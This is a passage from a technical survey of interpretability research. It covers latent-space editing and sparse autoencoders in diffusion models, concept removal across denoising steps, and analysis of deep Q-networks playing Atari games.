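Kwon and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because no skip connection feeds it directly. They also trained edits at other layers. Edits in the first six layers had hardly any visible effect, and edits well after the middle produced severe artefacts. Edits in the layers on either side of the middle worked but were difficult to tune.

Activation patching gives a better idea of what the middle layer contains. Haas and colleagues generated two images and swapped the middle-layer activations between the runs at every denoising step. This exchanged high-level properties such as gender between the images, but not their backgrounds.

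Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, replaced one image's middle-layer activations ($h_t$) with those from another. The person from the second image appeared with the colours and background of the first, but the picture was badly distorted. They traced the distortion to a mismatch with the skip connections. Within one run, the length of $h_t$ correlates with that of the matching skip features, roughly above 0.3 and more strongly near the start of sampling. Between runs on different images, the correlation is around zero. A swap therefore gives the second half of the network a combination it would not normally receive.

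Jeong and colleagues reduced the damage by rescaling the new activations to the length of the old ones and blending the two. A patch in a U-Net may therefore fail even when the middle layer contains the information, because the two inputs to the second half no longer fit together.

They suggest that the skip connections carry the colours and background. The swap alone can't show this, because the partly denoised image also enters the sampling formula directly and preserves some of the picture. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) supports the idea more directly by using the skip connections of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, to transfer style and content.

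If style mostly bypasses the middle, that would help explain why Kwon and colleagues could seldom change an image's overall style or its peripheral objects. But the middle still carries some information about style. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space to guide the style of a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image. In that model's middle layer, paintings by different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested.

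### When the layout and the details are settled

The same direction can have a different effect early and late in sampling because less of the image can still change in the later steps. Kwon and colleagues measured this by comparing the predicted clean image at each step with the original. In their face model, the prediction had nearly all of the original's visible attributes about halfway through the 1,000 steps, so they stopped editing there, at step 513 for a smile. Stopping much earlier left the smile barely visible, and continuing for too long degraded the image.

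For churches and bedrooms, edits of similar size had to continue to about step 370, so the halfway point is specific to the face model. In the face model's last 167 steps, Kwon and colleagues added fresh random noise, which improved fine details and left the person recognisable. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still uses the same sequence of editing, ordinary denoising and added noise.

The stopping points cannot show the order in which attributes settle. Kwon and colleagues computed them from the general similarity of the images and the CLIP distance between the two texts, so "young" and "smiling" get almost the same value. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on the order in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. They edited the noisy image $x_t$ at a single step and then let sampling continue normally. One edit was enough because the edited image passes to the next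 step.

To find a direction for the edit, Park and colleagues used the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$. They looked for the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top J^\top J\,v$$

This method finds the small change to the image that changes the middle layer most. SeFa does the same calculation in a GAN with a fixed weight matrix, but here the matrix depends on the image and the denoising step, so the directions do too. Measuring the change by ordinary distance in the middle layer assumes that this space is nearly flat. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids that assumption by using the map from noise to the final image.

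Edits at the first sampling step, $T$, changed coarse properties such as age or an animal's species. Edits at $0.6T$ changed details such as facial expression or nose colour. The directions also shifted from broad patterns to fine ones as sampling went on. In Stable Diffusion, the directions depended strongly on the text prompt until about $0.7T$ and less afterwards, which suggests that the prompt has most of its influence early. However, this result concerns the sensitivity of the middle layer, not the finished pictures.

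Park and colleagues could transfer a direction from one image to another at $T$, but the results were poor at $0.6T$. The Jacobian's main directions stayed similar from step to step in models trained on faces or flowers, but not in one trained on ImageNet. The stable directions that Kwon and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the narrow datasets they used. Like the GAN edits, these edits mixed attributes. Adding a beard turned a woman into a man, probably because few women in the training data have beards.

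A more recent model, presented in *Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), builds in the coarse-to-fine order by denoising a vector of semantic information slightly ahead of the image's textures. The paper reports that training converged about 100 times faster than for one earlier model and 33 times faster than for another. This fits the idea that content should come first, but the order may not be the only reason for the speedup.

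### A sparse autoencoder in h-space

A direction that reliably adds a smile may also change other features. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that scaling up a smile direction found with Asyrp also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender. They suspected that the direction mixed several features and trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer to separate them. The autoencoder treats each of the 64 image positions as a separate activation of 512 numbers, much like a token in a language model. Its dictionary has 65,536 entries in the main experiments.

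The dictionary comes without names, so He and colleagues again use CLIP. For each attribute, they train a linear map $W_\Delta$ that turns the dictionary activations $z$ into an edit. They then keep only the entries with the largest weights in this map:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta\,(a \odot z)$$

The vector $a$ contains the chosen strength for these entries and 0 for all others. With one entry selected, the edit applies a single direction wherever that entry is active. This direction comes from the CLIP-trained map, not the autoencoder's decoder, so a successful edit shows that the entry is active in useful places, but not that the entry's own dictionary direction represents a smile.

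To score the edits, He and colleagues divided the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes, both measured with an image classifier. The values after ± show the spread.

| Attribute | CASL | Asyrp | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 ± 2.32 | 3.20 ± 2.18 | 3.36 ± 2.06 |
| Big nose | 1.06 ± 0.61 | 0.94 ± 0.61 | 1.04 ± 0.78 |
| Young | 1.82 ± 1.12 | 1.69 ± 1.22 | 1.54 ± 0.99 |
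| Beard | 2.16 ± 1.08 | 1.74 ± 1.27 | 2.06 ± 1.54 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 ± 1.21 | 1.17 ± 1.00 | 1.30 ± 1.01 |

CASL has the highest average in every row, but each score comes from only 32 images, and its margins are small compared with the spread, except for smiling. The comparison with Asyrp is also uneven, because He and colleagues trained CASL's linear map on 1,000 images and Asyrp on 100. The score uses absolute changes, so removing a smile would count as much as adding one.

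A separate face-recognition network measured each result's similarity to the original face, where 1 means identical. CASL's smile edit scored 0.57 on average, Asyrp's scored 0.24, and reconstructing the photograph without any edit scored 0.94. CASL therefore preserved identity better than Asyrp in this test, but still changed it considerably.

He and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the selected dictionary entries. A single entry predicted its attribute with 66 to 76 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Sixteen entries together reached 82 to 99 percent. They claim more than 93 percent for all attributes, but their results for big noses and youth are lower. They report no classifier trained on the raw activations, so they do not show that the dictionary made the attributes easier to read. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such dictionaries usually did not do so in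 language models.

It is also unclear which steps the dictionary covers. According to the main text, the autoencoder learned from 50 steps in the noisier half of sampling, and the edit was made once. The appendix instead describes training at one fixed step and repeating the edit at every step down to 500. If the autoencoder was trained at only one step, the dictionary entries may not keep their meaning at the other steps where the edit uses them. Dictionaries trained across many steps are meant to address this problem.

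## Sparse autoencoders across the steps of a diffusion model

It is unclear which denoising steps CASL's dictionary covers, and the same question arises for any dictionary built for a diffusion model. The network recomputes its activations at every step, while its input changes from almost pure noise to an almost finished picture. Researchers must therefore either assume that a direction means the same thing at every step or account for how its meaning changes.

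### How many activations one image produces

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, recorded activations from three attention blocks in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle block has 8 by 8 positions and the other two have 16 by 16, so one step yields 576 vectors of 1,280 numbers, and fifty steps yield 28,800 vectors. The sampler runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The second run doubles the count to 57,600 vectors, or about 74 million numbers, for a single image. By comparison, a language model reading 300 tokens would produce 900 vectors at three layers.

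Activations from different steps often resemble each other. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval et al., 2026) compared the middle block's activations across the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first 10 to 15 steps formed a separate group, and later activations differed mainly in scale. Replacing each activation with a rescaled copy of one from at most nine steps earlier gave an average squared error of 14 percent of the activation's squared length. A shared dictionary therefore has a good chance of working for most of the run, though this is most doubtful in the early steps.

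### Reusing a dictionary from a single step

One design ignores the steps by training only on one-step generation. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that needs only one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 attention blocks, each of which adds its output to a running vector at every image position, as a transformer layer does. The researchers trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each of four blocks, using the vectors that the block added during one-step generation. Generating from 1.5 million captions gave 384 million vectors per block. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features, of which 20 were active at a time. The autoencoders explained 67 to 79 percent of the variance and had no dead features.

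The variance explained by these dictionaries stayed high over Turbo's four-step process and even over 20 steps of ordinary SDXL, a different model. This is evidence against directions changing their meaning with the noise level, which should have made the dictionaries fail at other steps. After the first few steps, the active entries also changed little from one step to the next.

This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. It used dictionaries with 160 active entries for vectors of 1,280 numbers, which is not very sparse. Small changes between neighbouring steps can also add up to a large change over the whole run. Good reconstruction doesn't prove that each entry keeps its meaning, either. Better evidence for that comes from example pictures in which entries learned from Turbo had recognisable effects on SDXL.

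The double run of the network complicates such edits. The sampler combines the prompted prediction $\epsilon_c$ and the unprompted one $\epsilon_\varnothing$ as

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $w$ is often 7.5. Suppose an edit shifts a prediction by $\delta$. If it shifts both predictions, the difference between them is unchanged and the result shifts by only $\delta$. If it shifts only the prompted one, the result shifts by $7.5\delta$. Surkov and colleagues added the entry in the prompted run and subtracted it in the other, which gives $14\delta$.

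To measure the effect of the dictionary entries, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They then moved the entries active on the pig into the bunny's run and compared the result with both images. On 296 such pairs, moving entries changed the image more towards the other prompt than moving single neurons did for the same amount of disturbance, except when the task was to delete an object. Moving entries also worked better than copying the whole activation, though Surkov and colleagues still call that simple method highly effective. The results of these two methods converged as they moved more entries.

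In SDXL Turbo, the middle block had little effect on these edits, although Kwon and colleagues had found that the middle of the U-Net worked best for their edits in small models of faces. A block in the second half mattered most for objects and details, and a later one for colour, material and style. The best place to edit can therefore differ between U-Nets.

### One dictionary per step

Tinaz and colleagues instead trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of the 50 steps. They trained one for each of three blocks and two runs of the network, making 18 in total. Covering every step would take 300. In the prompted run, autoencoders with 20 active dictionary entries explained 60 to 65 percent of the variance at the first step and 45 to 57 percent at the last.

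To name the entries, they generated images from 40,000 captions, had vision models outline the objects, and gave an entry an object's name if its region overlapped the object's enough. They could then predict where each object in a prompt would appear in the finished picture. Predictions from the middle block at the first step had an intersection over union of about 0.26 with the actual regions, when the model's predicted clean image still showed nothing recognisable.

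A score of 0.26 is hard to judge on its own, because marking the whole picture would get the same score for any object that fills 26 percent of it. Tinaz and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the entries. For ten objects, such as a bee, a book and a dog, they added the object's entries in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. They also added entries for a cartoon look, a beach and a painting across the whole picture.

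| Stage of the edit | Object in the intended quarter | Similarity to the intended style or scene rose |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Final | 23% | 78% |

Guessing would put the object in the right quarter 25 percent of the time. High scores are much easier to get in the second column, because any increase in similarity counted as a success. The average increase was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout forms first and the style later, which agrees with the coarse-to-fine order Park and colleagues found.

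The test conditions differed between stages, however. The edits that placed objects had a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage, which covered only a fifth of the run. Weaker or shorter edits could explain some of the decline, although the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures and could not have been much stronger. For the early style edits, Tinaz and colleagues had to find the counterpart of an entry such as "cartoon" by comparing word labels, because separate dictionaries have no common entries. A failed early edit may therefore mean either that style cannot yet be set or that the matched entry represented something else.

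Even this design relies on directions keeping their meaning for part of the run, since the dictionary from the first step supplied the edits for the first 40 percent of it.

### Sharing a dictionary to remove concepts

To stop a model from drawing in a certain artist's style, a developer has to suppress that style at every step, which is much more convenient with a single dictionary that covers all the steps. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two autoencoders, one for styles and one for objects, on all 50 steps of a Stable Diffusion model. Each was trained on a single block in the second half of the U-Net.

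They pooled the activations and did not tell the autoencoder which step each one came from. To find the entries for a concept $c$, they compared prompts with and without it:

$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i(t, c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t, \neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, \neg c)}$$

Here $\mu_i(t, c)$ is the average activation of entry $i$ at step $t$ on prompts with the concept, and $\mu_i(t, \neg c)$ is the average on prompts without it. If an entry makes up 5 percent of the total activation with the concept and 0.5 percent without it, its score is 0.045. Most entries scored close to zero.

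During generation, Cywiński and Deja multiply a high-scoring entry's activation by a negative number whenever it exceeds that entry's average. This pushes the image away from the concept instead of only removing the entry's contribution. The scores and averages are computed separately for each step. The design therefore assumes that an entry's direction stays the same across steps, but it allows the entries that represent a concept, and how strongly they activate, to change.

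They report the best results to that date on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing 50 styles and 20 objects, and say that the method withstands prompts designed to bring a removed concept back. The conditions suited a sparse autoencoder unusually well. The training prompts combined every object with every style and also included each object without a style, so each style appeared in about 2 percent of the prompts and each object in 5 percent. Features in ordinary captions aren't so consistently rare and independent of one another. The diffusion model had also been fine-tuned on the benchmark's styles and objects.

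Later methods change how the dictionary organises concepts. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds labels to training so that each concept concentrates in fewer entries. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) leaves concepts spread over many entries but trains the patterns for different concepts to be distinct. The number of steps may also become less of a problem in practice. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), another removal method, notes that SDXL Turbo has attracted attention for its speed. With only one to four steps, directions have little chance to drift.

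A shared dictionary can also take the step as an input. TIDE, which Huang and colleagues developed for diffusion transformers, rescales and shifts each activation by amounts that depend on the step before encoding it. This would suit the later steps of a Stable Diffusion run, where the activations differ mainly in scale. It would not help with a feature whose direction changes, because the dictionary stays the same across steps.

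### One code for a whole run

Yeung and colleagues encode the whole run at once. They take the activations at one image position from six steps, spaced about ten apart, and describe all six with a single set of active entries. Each entry has one direction per step, and these directions may differ.

Training directly on the joined activations has a drawback. If a feature appears early and persists, its entry has to reproduce it at every later step, so the dictionary spends most of its effort on what has stayed the same. Yeung and colleagues therefore fit a linear map from each recorded step to the next and keep only what it fails to predict:

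$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The autoencoder receives $(a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$, where $a_0$ is the first activation. If the activation is a single number that is 0 at the first two recorded steps, jumps to 1 at the third and then keeps 90 percent of its value at each later step, the six activations are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. With $W$ equal to 0.9 and $b$ equal to 0, the autoencoder receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An entry has to describe only the change at the third step, because the linear maps supply the later values.

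Chen and Liu carried an edit forward through a recurrent network in a similar way, but they used the Jacobians of each run, whereas the maps here are averages over 50,000 images. These maps explained 67 percent of the variance at the later steps, compared with 57 percent for copying the previous activation. Directions therefore persist considerably over ten steps, but allowing them to change improves the prediction.

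In the main test, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps and compared the dictionary activations with those of an unswitched run. A linear classifier then used the difference to predict the step at which the prompt was switched, with a chance accuracy of 25 percent.

| Design | Switch located, all entries | Switch located, five entries | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, unpredicted changes |
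|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, unpredicted changes | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Whole run, plain activations | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| One dictionary per step, unpredicted changes | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| One shared dictionary | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

The task suits the proposed design, which trains each entry to record a change at a particular time. Even so, separate dictionaries for each step did better when the classifier used all entries, because knowing which entry is active already identifies the step. However, separate dictionaries don't let researchers follow an entry from one step to the next. The classifier also did better on the raw difference between activations, scoring 51 percent, so the proposed dictionary did not make the timing easier to read.

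The advantage over the plain whole-run dictionary also depends on dictionary size. It fell from 19 percentage points with 1,920 entries to 13 with 3,840, 10 with 7,680 and 2 with 15,360, and the last difference could be chance. A sparse autoencoder normally has more entries than there are numbers in its input, here 7,680, and only the largest dictionary did. When the classifier was limited to five entries, the new design still led by about 7 points with the largest dictionary.

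Knowing when something changed also doesn't fully explain the change. Five entries of the new dictionary contained almost no information about what kind of edit the switch involved. They scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing, and the plain whole-run dictionary scored 0.55.

The designs differed little at steering. Yeung and colleagues adjusted the edits so that each changed the picture by the same amount, then measured how much closer the picture came to the new prompt. The only clear difference was that the shared dictionary was outperformed at the larger of two edit sizes. Adding the difference between average activations, without any dictionary, gave results in the same range. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar result with probes on language models.

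### One dictionary for four blocks and 50 steps

The designs so far keep a separate dictionary for each block. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, train a single dictionary of 10,240 entries on four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. Leaving out constant offsets, the encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E\,A_b(x) + \phi_t + \phi_{b,t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the vector that block $b$ adds at step $t$, rescaled to a common size. $A_b$ is a small learned adjustment for each block, and $E$ is the shared encoder. The terms $\phi_t$ and $\phi_{b,t}$ make entries more or less likely to activate depending on the step and block.

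Lei and Yao report that their dictionary explains 60 percent of the variance on average, against 51 percent for the four separate dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues, and has about a quarter as many parameters. However, they ran the older dictionaries only on Turbo's single step and their own on SDXL's 50, so the two reconstructed different activations. The older dictionaries also did much worse in this comparison than in Surkov and colleagues' tests, where dictionaries half the size explained more than 70 percent on average with 20 active entries. Those tests used other captions, but the gap is large enough to make the comparison unreliable.

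The older design did better on one measure. For eight kinds of object, Lei and Yao picked the ten most relevant entries, then repeated the selection with the same prompts and different starting noise. The overlap between the two selections (entries in both divided by entries in either) was 0.74 for the one-step dictionaries and 0.53 for the dictionary shared across steps. They suspect random differences accumulate over 50 steps, so they average over several samples of starting noise.

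In the same study, removing the step information from the encoder lowered the overlap between selections from different parts of the run only from 0.735 to 0.720, so providing the step made little difference to which entries were found. But the entries most active for each concept changed during the run. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between a concept's top five entries at the first step and its top five at later steps fell from 0.75 to 0.49. Activity also shifted towards later blocks. Even if every direction keeps its meaning, different directions may represent a concept at different steps, and an edit based on the early entries would miss part of the concept later.

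To remove a concept, Lei and Yao subtract the ten most relevant entries in each block. On 142 prompts prone to producing nudity, a detector found exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits, in 59 images from the unmodified SDXL. After the edit, it found them in one image, which showed a bare foot. The best earlier method left 16 such images, according to published figures. These counts don't measure how well the edit preserved the rest of the picture.

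Other removals show that the entries do not correspond neatly to concepts. One entry was among the top ten for horses, cats and dogs and responded to the body of a four-legged animal, so suppressing it for one species affects the others. When Lei and Yao removed a horse, the model sometimes replaced it with a person of similar outline. When they removed a green truck, the background turned green. Styles such as cyberpunk were harder to remove than objects, and using 50 entries per block instead of ten only weakened them.

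### Diffusion transformers and diffusion language models

Diffusion transformers let researchers separate the effects of the U-Net from those of denoising in steps. They divide the noisy image into patches and keep one vector per patch, to which every layer adds its output. Tinaz and colleagues needed very strong early edits, probably because information bypassed these edits through the U-Net's skip connections and the run without a prompt. They expect a diffusion transformer to solve the problem with skip connections. Surkov and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on one layer of FLUX Schnell, a fast diffusion transformer, and showed a few successful edits.

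Yeung and colleagues studied DiT-XL/2, a 28-layer diffusion transformer that generates images of a requested class, such as a breed of dog. They used the vectors that the fourteenth layer adds to the residual stream at five points in the run. Linear maps between these points explained 43 percent of the variance, compared with 67 percent in Stable Diffusion. The two figures come from different models with somewhat different gaps between the recorded steps, so the difference may not be due to the architecture. Still, they are no evidence that a residual stream, which connects only the layers within one step, makes activations more stable from step to step.

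Yeung and colleagues repeated the timing test by switching the requested class at one of three points, and compared their dictionary with one modelled on TIDE. Using five entries, their dictionary identified the switch point in 62 percent of cases and the TIDE-style dictionary in 54 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With all entries, the figures were 80 and 51 percent. A classifier given only the total size of the change in dictionary activations did better, reaching 85 percent for their dictionary and 90 percent for the TIDE-style one, because earlier switches change the activations more. With size removed from the comparison, the two dictionaries were level on five entries, but theirs kept its lead on all entries, so its pattern of active entries does contain more information about timing.

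A diffusion transformer for images therefore has a residual stream within each step and lacks the U-Net skip connections that let information bypass an edit. But its activations still change between steps, and its outputs still have no names, unlike a language model's tokens.

Diffusion language models remove the second of these difficulties. A common type starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps, usually with a transformer. Its outputs are words, so a logit lens can decode each layer's activations into a likely word for a masked position at any step. The remaining difference from an ordinary language model is that it processes the same position repeatedly, with more of the neighbouring tokens visible each time. Training a dictionary on heavily masked text and testing it on lightly masked text would therefore show how much feature directions change with the noise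 level alone.

Small shifts from edits can add up over the steps of an image diffusion model. But if a diffusion language model passes only its chosen tokens to the next step, an edit too weak to change those tokens has no effect on later steps.

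## Deep Q-networks: hidden layers trained to predict reward

A deep Q-network (DQN) plays a game by estimating how much reward will follow each available move. DQNs are hard to interpret because they learn to predict future reward, which depends on only part of what is on the screen. They don't have the gates of LSTMs, the rival network of GANs or the denoising steps of diffusion models. Each output corresponds to a named move, but Ms. Pac-Man has only nine moves, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens.

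### A target that moves during training

At each step $t$, the network receives the state $s_t$ of the game, chooses an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of this reward and all later ones, where a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its size. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1, for example 0.99. The Q-value $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the player always chooses the best move, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

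$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a')\big]$$

In words, a move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it. Q-learning turns this equation into a training target $y_t$ and penalises the squared distance from it:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}, a'), \qquad \text{loss} = \big(Q(s_t, a_t) - y_t\big)^2$$

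Suppose a move earns a reward of 1 and the highest Q-value in the next state is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 10.9. If the estimate for the next state later rises to 12, the target for the same move becomes 12.88. A DQN's targets change with its own estimates, whereas the next word in a training text is fixed. To slow these changes, developers compute the targets with a copy of the network ($Q_{\text{target}}$ in the formula) and update the copy's weights only at intervals.

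The standard network for Atari games takes the four most recent frames as input, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the earlier frames supply information that a single frame lacks. Three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, typically of 512 units, process the frames. If $h$ is the vector of activations in that last hidden layer, the Q-values are

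$$Q(s, a) = w_a^\top h + b_a$$

with one weight vector $w_a$ and one offset $b_a$ per action. This is the counterpart of a language model's unembedding, so a researcher can split each Q-value into contributions from the units of the last hidden layer. Earlier layers have no such map to the output, because each layer replaces the activations of the one before.

### What the hidden layers need to keep

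Training only compares the network's Q-values with their targets, so if two situations have the same Q-values for every move, the network can give them identical activations without increasing the loss. A GAN's generator, by contrast, needs information about every object it draws. A DQN may also have to distinguish screens that look almost the same. In the submarine game Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the player has picked up a diver, which determines whether surfacing refills the air supply or loses the player a life.

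Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, tested how much of a game's general rules a trained network had learned. They built a DQN variant that also had to reconstruct the screen from its 256-number hidden layer. After training it on Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet right beside a route the agent had followed during training. The agent repeated its old moves and passed the pellet without collecting it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left edge, a tactic that had worked only for the original formation.

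They argue that training does not push the network to model the relation between the player and a pellet if it can get the right Q-values from features of the situations it saw in training. Both tests are single handmade examples, so they do not show how common such failures are. When they gave reconstructing the screen ten or a hundred times more weight in training, the reconstructed pictures improved but the score fell by about 45 percent. This suggests that accurate reconstruction and good play are competing aims.

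*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether hidden layers trained for one reward are useful for another. The researchers trained DQNs to reach a goal in a small maze, froze their hidden layers, and trained new output layers for a goal elsewhere in the same maze. With ordinary ReLU units and no extra training objective, the frozen layers did worse overall than a network trained from scratch, although they helped with very similar goals. The walls and possible moves stayed the same, so a general description of the maze should have helped with every goal.

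Wang and colleagues improved transfer by adding other prediction tasks to the original training or by using a different kind of unit with sparser activations, but transfer never succeeded with a linear output layer. The frozen layers therefore contained some information about other goals, but not in a form that one linear map could turn into good Q-values. This suggests that linear probes and steering vectors may work poorly here, because they rely on such information lying along single directions.

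### Small gaps between large values

The agent chooses whichever move has the largest Q-value. Suppose the network gives 10.2 for up, 10.1 for left and 10.0 for right. If a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction lowers the value for up by 1 percent, to 10.098, and leaves the others unchanged, the agent goes left. If a different error adds 5 to all three values, they become 15.2, 15.1 and 15.0, and the agent still goes up. The squared error for up is about 0.01 in the first case, where the move changed, and 25 for each action in the second, where it didn't.

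A language model's softmax also ignores a constant added to every score, but its training loss ignores the constant too, so training doesn't push the model to get it right. Q-learning does penalise errors in the shared level. In the example, being wrong about the level by 5 adds 25 to the loss, while swapping the values for up and left adds only 0.01 for each move. Training therefore pushes the network much harder to represent how good a situation is than to represent which move is slightly better.

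The same mismatch appears in the last hidden layer. The difference between the Q-values of two actions $a$ and $b$ is

$$Q(s, a) - Q(s, b) = (w_a - w_b)^\top h + b_a - b_b$$

With nine actions, at most eight independent directions in the layer affect which action has the highest predicted value. A 512-unit layer therefore has at least 504 other dimensions along which an error cannot change the chosen action. A standard sparse autoencoder weights errors in all 512 dimensions equally, so it may use most of its dictionary to represent variation that has no effect on play.

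One remedy is to train the autoencoder's dictionary entries both to reconstruct the agent's activations and to predict the scores the agent gives to its possible actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for agents that place shapes in buckets. The second goal encourages entries that matter for behaviour, but it also makes the dictionary a less independent check on what the network represents.

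Some changed moves do little harm, however. If the Q-values in the example are correct, going left instead of up lowers the expected return by only 0.1. In a vertical corridor of Ms. Pac-Man, pushing the joystick left or right makes no immediate difference, so some gaps between Q-values should be close to zero. The share of changed moves can therefore exaggerate the damage from a poor reconstruction. A better test would be to replace the activations with their reconstructions during whole games and compare the scores.

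### Maps, neurons and heat maps

Early work on interpreting DQNs relied on visualisation. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) recorded the activations of a DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and plotted each state as a point using t-SNE, which tries to keep states with similar activations close together in two or three dimensions. The paper then coloured the points by Q-value and by properties such as the ball's position, which were extracted with handwritten code.

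In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, good players dig a tunnel along one side so that the ball gets behind the wall. The map had separate clusters for the stages of this plan. Once the agent entered the clusters for digging on the left, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster contained states caused by a bug in the game that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel.

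Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer represents how the game works and not just what the screen looks like. We would also expect this if the layer groups states by their value, since a ball behind the wall earns points however it got there.

The maps also helped explain poor play. In Seaquest, the agent has to bring six divers to the surface before it earns anything for them. The map separated states where the agent had collected a diver from states where it had not, but having a diver did not raise the estimated value, and the agent never collected more than two. In Pacman, states with a visible bonus worth 100 points had lower values than other states. Zahavy's group blames the common practice of clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes the bonus worth no more than a single pellet.

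A t-SNE map does not give researchers a direction to add to an activation, or show whether the network uses the property that separates two clusters. But researchers could later get exact labels for a linear probe at every frame of an Atari game, because the console's 1,024 bits of memory encode the full state of the game, whereas Bau's group needed a segmentation network to label a GAN's images.

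The Atari Model Zoo made these analyses easier to repeat. Such and colleagues collected agents trained with seven methods, including DQN and two later variants, on 55 games. In one of these variants, they found a channel that responded to submarines in Seaquest. The first layers sometimes contained edge detectors, but these were never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs, perhaps because the games are visually simple.

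When the researchers added noise to the screen, agents that learn directly which action to choose seemed to cope better than those that estimate values, with some exceptions. Small gaps between Q-values would help explain this, but the methods also differ in other ways.

Another popular tool, the saliency map, shows which parts of the screen affect the output. In a common version, the researcher blurs one small patch of the screen, which turns the state $s$ into $s'$, and colours the patch by

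$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s', a) - Q(s, a)\big)^2$$

For a DQN, this score can be misleading in the same way as the reconstruction error. If blurring a patch adds 5 to every Q-value in the earlier example, the patch scores 12.5 for each action, but the move stays the same. If blurring another patch lowers only the value for up, by 0.15, that patch scores about 0.01, but the move changes. A bright region can therefore mark something that affects the value of the situation but not the decision.

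Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps for game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims about agents' behaviour they found in 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim they cite as unfalsifiable is a caption by Zahavy's group that describes a diver in Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". The map shows that the diver's pixels affect the output, but it can't show that the agent mistook the diver for an enemy.

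Atrey and colleagues propose testing such claims by changing the state of the game. For Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which seems to show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel in another place should also stand out. Using a version of the game in which they could move objects freely, the researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right. The highlighted region did not move to the tunnel's new position, even when the researchers also mirrored the ball and paddle.

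Their agent was not a DQN, but it used the same type of convolutional network. The DQN that Zahavy's group studied dug its tunnel on the left, and if an agent has only ever been rewarded for tunnels on one side, nothing in its training pushes it to learn a general concept of a tunnel. In that case, the original saliency map may have correctly identified important pixels, and the mistake would be inferring a human concept from them.

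### Twenty-four networks and their dictionaries

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to DQNs, which the paper describes as the first such application. DuPlessie trained 24 networks on Ms. Pac-Man for 20,000 games each. Each network had three convolutional layers, two hidden layers of 512 units and nine outputs, with fewer than 880,000 weights in total. Unlike the standard Atari network, each received only the current frame, in colour, and chose a move on every fifth frame.

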